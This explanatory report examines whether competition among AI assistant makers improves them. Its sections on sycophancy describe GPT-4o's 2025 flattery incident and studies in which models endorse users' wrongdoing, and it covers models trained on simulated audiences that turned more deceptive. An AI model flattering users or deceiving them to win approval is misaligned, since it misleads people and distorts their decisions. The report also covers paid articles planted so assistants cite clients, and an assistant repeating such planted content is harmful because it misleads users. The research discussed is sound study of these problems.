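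Burch (2026), in *Artificial Influence*, puts OpenAI's infrastructure costs at $1.4 trillion over the next decade, or $140 billion a year. That is about $117 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $20 billion, or about $17 for each of those users. Businesses will probably pay for much of the gap, and OpenAI may renegotiate or abandon some of its plans, but it still needs far more revenue.

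OpenAI's ads bring in less than a dollar per user so far, while Meta earns more than $50 a year in advertising per daily user of its apps, so OpenAI has both a strong need and plenty of room to show more ads. Google is under less pressure. Alphabet expected to invest between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*, but its search business takes in a billion dollars about every day and a half. OpenAI's ad revenue in August was running at a billion dollars a year.

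People who dislike ads can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or an open-weight model, which in the simple model of advertising keeps ChatGPT's ad load down. If Gemini starts showing ads, ChatGPT's users will have one fewer large ad-free alternative, and OpenAI could add more ads with less risk of losing users. ChatGPT would then face less pressure from the same number of rivals.

It is too early to measure how many users ChatGPT has lost because of ads. Its sessions rose from July 2026, while ads were spreading to more countries, so there has been no visible mass departure of users. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads, and most of ChatGPT's users have seen ads for less time.

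### Which stage of Doctorow's sequence is this?

ChatGPT seems to be late in the first stage, when a platform is good to its users at its investors' expense. It still offers a free service that keeps improving, and people can move much of the information it holds about them to a rival. The free months in India and the bubble tea in China are typical ways to attract users at this stage.

The second stage may already have begun, if the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC is right. It argues in *Advertising Will Change AI* that developers will put advertisers' needs before users', because advertisers are now a second customer, and the one "with the real money". Advertisers are not yet OpenAI's main source of money. In August, its annualized ad revenue was equal to only 5 percent of its total revenue in 2025. Advertisers also receive less data than they would like, and a free user who dislikes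 the ads can trade them for a lower message limit, though TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT's ad-free option so you don't have to* warns that this can also remove some features.

Google's AI Mode fits the second stage better, because it shows several ads in one answer and more in its replies to follow-up questions. But it belongs to a search business that has sold ads since 2000, and the experiment with more prominent ads suggested that searchers sometimes find ads useful. Meta AI is harder to place, because Meta collects the benefit through its other apps and the assistant may not get worse.

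None of the assistants has reached the third stage, in which the company also takes value back from its business customers. OpenAI is still recruiting advertisers, and five times as many had used its platform by late October as by late August.

AI assistants may not follow the rest of Doctorow's sequence. Google's first ads were also small, labelled and separate from the results, and two decades later a court that examined its search engine in detail did not find that its results had got worse. Facebook developed differently, and its users had much more to lose by leaving. OpenAI has said it will always offer a version of ChatGPT without ads, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that the company has left open whether ads will spread to other paid plans.

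## Which qualities of an AI assistant does rivalry reward?

ChatGPT users can see its ads and leave because of them. They can also tell roughly whether an assistant is fast, cheap and able to do what they ask, and rivalry has served them well on these qualities. Prices fell 200-fold in the sixteen months after GPT-4's release, and on some tests the best models are now hard to tell apart. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared the five models that scored highest on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Their scores were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, though they still differed by 9.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

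Users are much worse at judging whether an assistant is honest with them, whether someone has planted the sources behind its answers, and how carefully its maker tested it. If rival assistants' abilities keep converging, companies may also have more reason to compete on other qualities, such as how pleasant an assistant is to talk to.

### How training on approval produced flattery

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. One cause is the way companies train assistants. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's process. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on good example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", such as whether an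 answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The result depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness makes up 80 percent of the total, the honest answer wins, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins, 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes the model more flattering.

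OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal seems to have weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy. The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. ChatGPT began to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

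The tests before the launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users. It has since added one and promised to block launches over such problems even when users react well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

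Something similar happened at Bing, where a bug made the results worse and people searched more. In both cases, the company's usual measures looked good while the service got worse. OpenAI withdrew its update because the flattery was too extreme to miss. A milder version would have passed the same tests, and perhaps nobody would have complained.

OpenAI's account does not mention competitors, and a monopolist could also train its model on thumbs-up ratings. Rivalry makes the problem worse only if flattery attracts users.

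### Do people choose the assistant that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people prefer flattery, at least to criticism. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these cases.

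The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either sided with them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair", so they had not noticed the flattery.

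Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. However, they measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not which product they went on to use. They also compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved, with no neutral version, so they could not tell how much flattery people like best.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closer to answering that. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. After participants said which way they were leaning, the researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. But people found the more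 sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference is only marginally significant.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. All the models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but newer models were no worse than older ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has fallen by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

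Assistants competed fiercely during these years, so this is good evidence against a continuing race to flatter, but competition has not eliminated flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want, which would explain both sets of results. People may prefer an assistant that sides with them to one that criticizes them, but dislike one that flatters them too much. Competition would then keep flattery at the level people enjoy, even if less would be better for them.

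Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart. It instead brought them closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because it gave them useful information as well as validation. The more sycophantic version had almost no such effect. Participants were mostly making well-defined decisions, though, and an assistant has fewer useful facts to offer someone who has fallen out with a friend.

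Measurements of sycophancy depend on the test. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of the answers, and another in which turning a user's assertion into a question greatly changed the score. A company could therefore improve its model's score on one test while the model remained as sycophantic on the others.

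Flattery can be profitable even when nobody enjoys it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models an assistant whose users don't know how reliable it is on their subject, and whose maker wants it to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the maker does best by moving some answers towards what the user already believes, because users are less likely to discover those errors, as in the fact-checking example when the chance of discovery was low. If users check every answer equally often, the maker does best by exaggerating in the other direction, away from the user's beliefs. In this model, honesty is not the most profitable policy under any pattern of checking.

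The model includes no competing company. But flattery spreads to more answers when the advertised reliability is high enough, and a company with strong rivals has good reason to advertise high scores.

### Private tests and public rankings

Public rankings should help users, because competition protects a quality better when someone can show it to them. The best-known chatbot ranking is Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Models gain points for winning and more for beating strong opponents. But Arena measures which answer visitors prefer, so a charming answer with a mistake can win.

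Companies have also learned how to do well on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models. It found that Arena let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

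Testing many versions raises a company's score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, but luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will typically be about 20 points too high. On Arena's scale, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of its contests against the other model. This advantage is small, but it can change the order when the leading models are close together.

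The version of a model that a company tests may also differ from the one it releases. Meta took second place on Arena with an experimental Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the version people could download came 32nd when Arena tested it.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. The data is valuable because companies can train on it. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

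Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and believed Arena was showing Cohere's models too rarely. Arena's organizers disputed the findings and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. Singh and colleagues accept that private tests have legitimate uses, but they want Arena to limit their number and publish every score.

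### Training models to win an audience

A company could go further and train a model directly on the reactions of the people it wants to win over. El and Zou did this with simulated audiences for social media posts, sales and elections. The models trained to sell raised their sales by 6.3 percent and used 14 percent more deceptive marketing. Those trained to campaign won 4.9 percent more votes, with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

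These results show what such training can do to a model, but simulated customers never receive the product. Real ones may find out that a seller lied and go elsewhere. The percentages also don't show how common deception was to begin with, so even a large increase may leave it rare. The experiment applies more to sellers and politicians who use AI than to assistants, whose users come back every day and have more chances to notice problems.

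### Paid articles written for assistants

When an assistant searches the web, its answer depends on the pages it finds, which other people can influence. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants will cite or recommend it. It resembles search spam, but it can work without anyone visiting the page.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated a Chinese GEO operation by paying a vendor to publish two articles about a company they had made up. They searched for other clients promoted by the accounts that published the articles, used those clients to find more accounts, and kept the accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as copied titles or posts about the same client on the same day. They analyzed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, which had published 466,357 promotional articles.

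These accounts have very few followers. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median was nine. The articles increasingly rank the products in a category and put the client's first, because people often ask assistants which brand to buy. In the main group of Bilibili accounts, these rankings rose from 16 percent of articles in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025.

The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations and checked which pages they cited.

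| What counts as a page from the network | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| The author is one of the network's accounts | 4.5% |
| As above, or the page appears to be a copy of the network's work | 7.2% |
| As above, or the page mentions the client | 20% |

The last figure includes genuine articles about the clients, so it is an upper limit. Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, relied on the network most. More than a quarter of its citations were to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns. When asked to rank road bike makers, Wenxin twice repeated a slogan about "one king and four queens" from the network's articles. The king was a paying client.

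It is less clear that the articles win customers. In a test of 14 product categories, the assistants named the network's client in 52 percent of answers and the category's leading brand in 68 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant after allowing for the small number of questions. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these little-known clients without the articles, and some had genuine press coverage. Clients that bought more articles were not named more often. The promotion also did not always keep bad news out of the answers. When Tang and colleagues asked about a stock-advice company that regulators had penalized, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty.

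Eight of the nine assistants cited the network's articles or apparent copies. A maker could win trust by filtering better, but users would have trouble noticing, since researchers needed months of data to map the network. Someone who buys a mediocre bicycle on an assistant's advice is unlikely to trace the advice to a paid article.

Assistants also cite machine-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16 percent of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such pages can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes. But the sources available to assistants may get worse, because reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) more often than sites that spread misinformation do.

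### Could rival assistants use up the web?

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why the best websites might be the first to block AI search engines. A website that lets the engines read its pages earns money from the visitors they send. A website that blocks them can earn money from subscriptions or licences instead, but has to pay a fixed cost to set these up. As engines answer more questions themselves, they keep more of each page's value and send fewer visitors.

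Suppose visits used to earn a website 10 units for each unit of quality, where quality runs from 0 to 1. Subscriptions would earn it 6 per unit of quality, minus a fixed cost of 2. The best website, with a quality of 1, would make 4 by leaving for subscriptions, so it stays until the engines keep more than 60 percent of the value of its visits. If they keep 70 percent, visits earn only 3 per unit of quality, and every website with a quality above two-thirds is better off leaving. A website with a quality of 0.5 stays, since it makes 1.5 from visits and would make only 1 from subscriptions.

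The websites that stay also earn less, so they publish less and shift to live data and other short-lived content that an AI answer cannot easily replace. Beyond a certain level of extraction, new pages no longer make up for the ones that go out of date, and the open web dies out.

A single search engine that plans for the long run avoids this, because losing its sources would hurt it. With ten engines, each still gains by keeping more of a page's value, but it would get only a tenth of the future benefit of its own restraint. Peyronnet proves that as the number of engines grows, extraction rises towards the level at which the web dies out. If there are enough engines and each cares only about today's answers, extraction exceeds that level. The first result depends on the assumption that each further increase in extraction does at least as much damage as the one before.

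In theory, this is a clear case of more rivals making things worse for everyone, even if none of them is dishonest. Ostrom's fishers faced the same problem. Peyronnet notes that an engine that holds back loses out unless the others commit to doing the same. Even users who always prefer a direct answer would be better off in the long run if the engines took less.

The model has not been tested against data, though some of its parts have support. In one study Peyronnet cites, Google's AI summaries cut visits to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. In another, about 25 percent of the thousand most popular websites restricted AI crawlers, compared with about 10 percent of the top million. But many people, including Wikipedia's volunteers, write online without being paid for visits. Peyronnet also cites a model in which AI takes over the easy contributions and average quality rises,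 much as the remaining questions on Stack Overflow became harder.

### When can biased assistants still serve users?

There is also a theoretical argument for rivalry. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can do almost as well with several biased assistants as with one that shares all of the user's goals, provided that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to the user's own. This can happen even if no single company shares the user's goals, because their biases can offset one another.

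In one example, a doctor consults AI models made by drug companies. Suppose a patient would gain 6 from drug A and 8 from drug B. Each company cares about the patient's gain, but adds 3 for its own drug and subtracts 3 for its rival's. A's maker therefore values the two drugs at 9 and 5, and B's maker values them at 3 and 11. The companies' values average 6 for A and 8 for B, the same as the patient's gains.

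If A's model recommends drug A to such patients, B's maker can offer an honest model. The doctor switches to it and prescribes drug B, so B's maker gains. The general proof works the same way. If the doctor were getting much worse advice than an honest model would give, at least one company would gain by winning the doctor over with an honest model, so the bad advice cannot last. If some mix of the companies' goals is within 0.05 of the user's goals on a scale from 0 to 1, the user loses at most 0.1.

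The argument fails if all the companies share a bias. If both drug makers also earned more from longer treatments, no mix of their goals would remove that preference, and neither would gain by being honest about it. Companies with different political leanings may balance one another. But if every AI company gains when users feel flattered or spend more time with its assistant, adding another company with the same incentive will not help.

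The user also has to know which assistant gives the best results. The version of the argument that needs the fewest other assumptions has the user evaluate every model and pick the best one. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study could not do this, since they preferred the flattering AI and often thought it was objective. A hospital that tests several models on past patients' cases comes much closer to meeting this condition than a person asking for advice.

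Collina and colleagues tested the main condition by writing 100 variations of an instruction to rate films, which produced 100 imperfect imitations of an average viewer. The best weighted mix had about 70 percent less error than the best single imitation, but a simple average did worse, so having many models is not enough unless someone finds the right weights. In small simulated markets, users did better as companies entered, and adding a second company brought a significant gain in most cases. The researchers describe these experiments as very simple and their theoretical model as highly stylized, since it assumes that companies and users act optimally.

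*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to users who want different things, as real users do. If companies can adapt their models to each person, everyone can still do about as well as with an unbiased model. If each company must offer everyone the same model, competition can leave users with assistants that give them no useful information, unless a stronger condition holds. But the personal details that let an assistant adapt to someone also make it harder for that person to switch to another.

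Other economic models are less encouraging. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), firms rent a general AI model and train it further on their own data to build a product. When they compete harder on price, they use less data, and their products get worse. English hospitals may have let quality fall in a similar way when they competed on price in the 1990s. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites work showing that competition can make users as a whole worse off even when each company's model becomes more accurate.

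### Does rivalry make companies less careful?

The theory by Collina and colleagues includes only users' preferences, and some users want help breaking into other people's computers. An assistant that helps them satisfies its customers but harms other people. Competition is therefore less able to protect safety than honesty, because even a well-informed user may have no reason to leave an unsafe assistant.

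Several reports suggest that rivalry has made companies hurry. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce any such change publicly.

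These cases show what companies and their staff said about rivalry, but nobody has compared similar developers under stronger and weaker competition. Shorter tests can also be better if software does more of the testing.

Restraint has sometimes depended on what rivals were doing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. It released Claude to the public in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, and explained that Claude's lead over what others had released had shrunk.

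Rivals can also check one another. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. Few outsiders have the skill and computing power to do such tests, and a competitor has a good reason to look for faults. But either company could have refused to take part.

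In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot accepted a lower score on a hacking test that its competitors also care about. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Anyone can also download Kimi and train it further, which might restore some of what Moonshot removed. Moonshot does not seem to have lost its position as a result. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index of overall performance on December 3.
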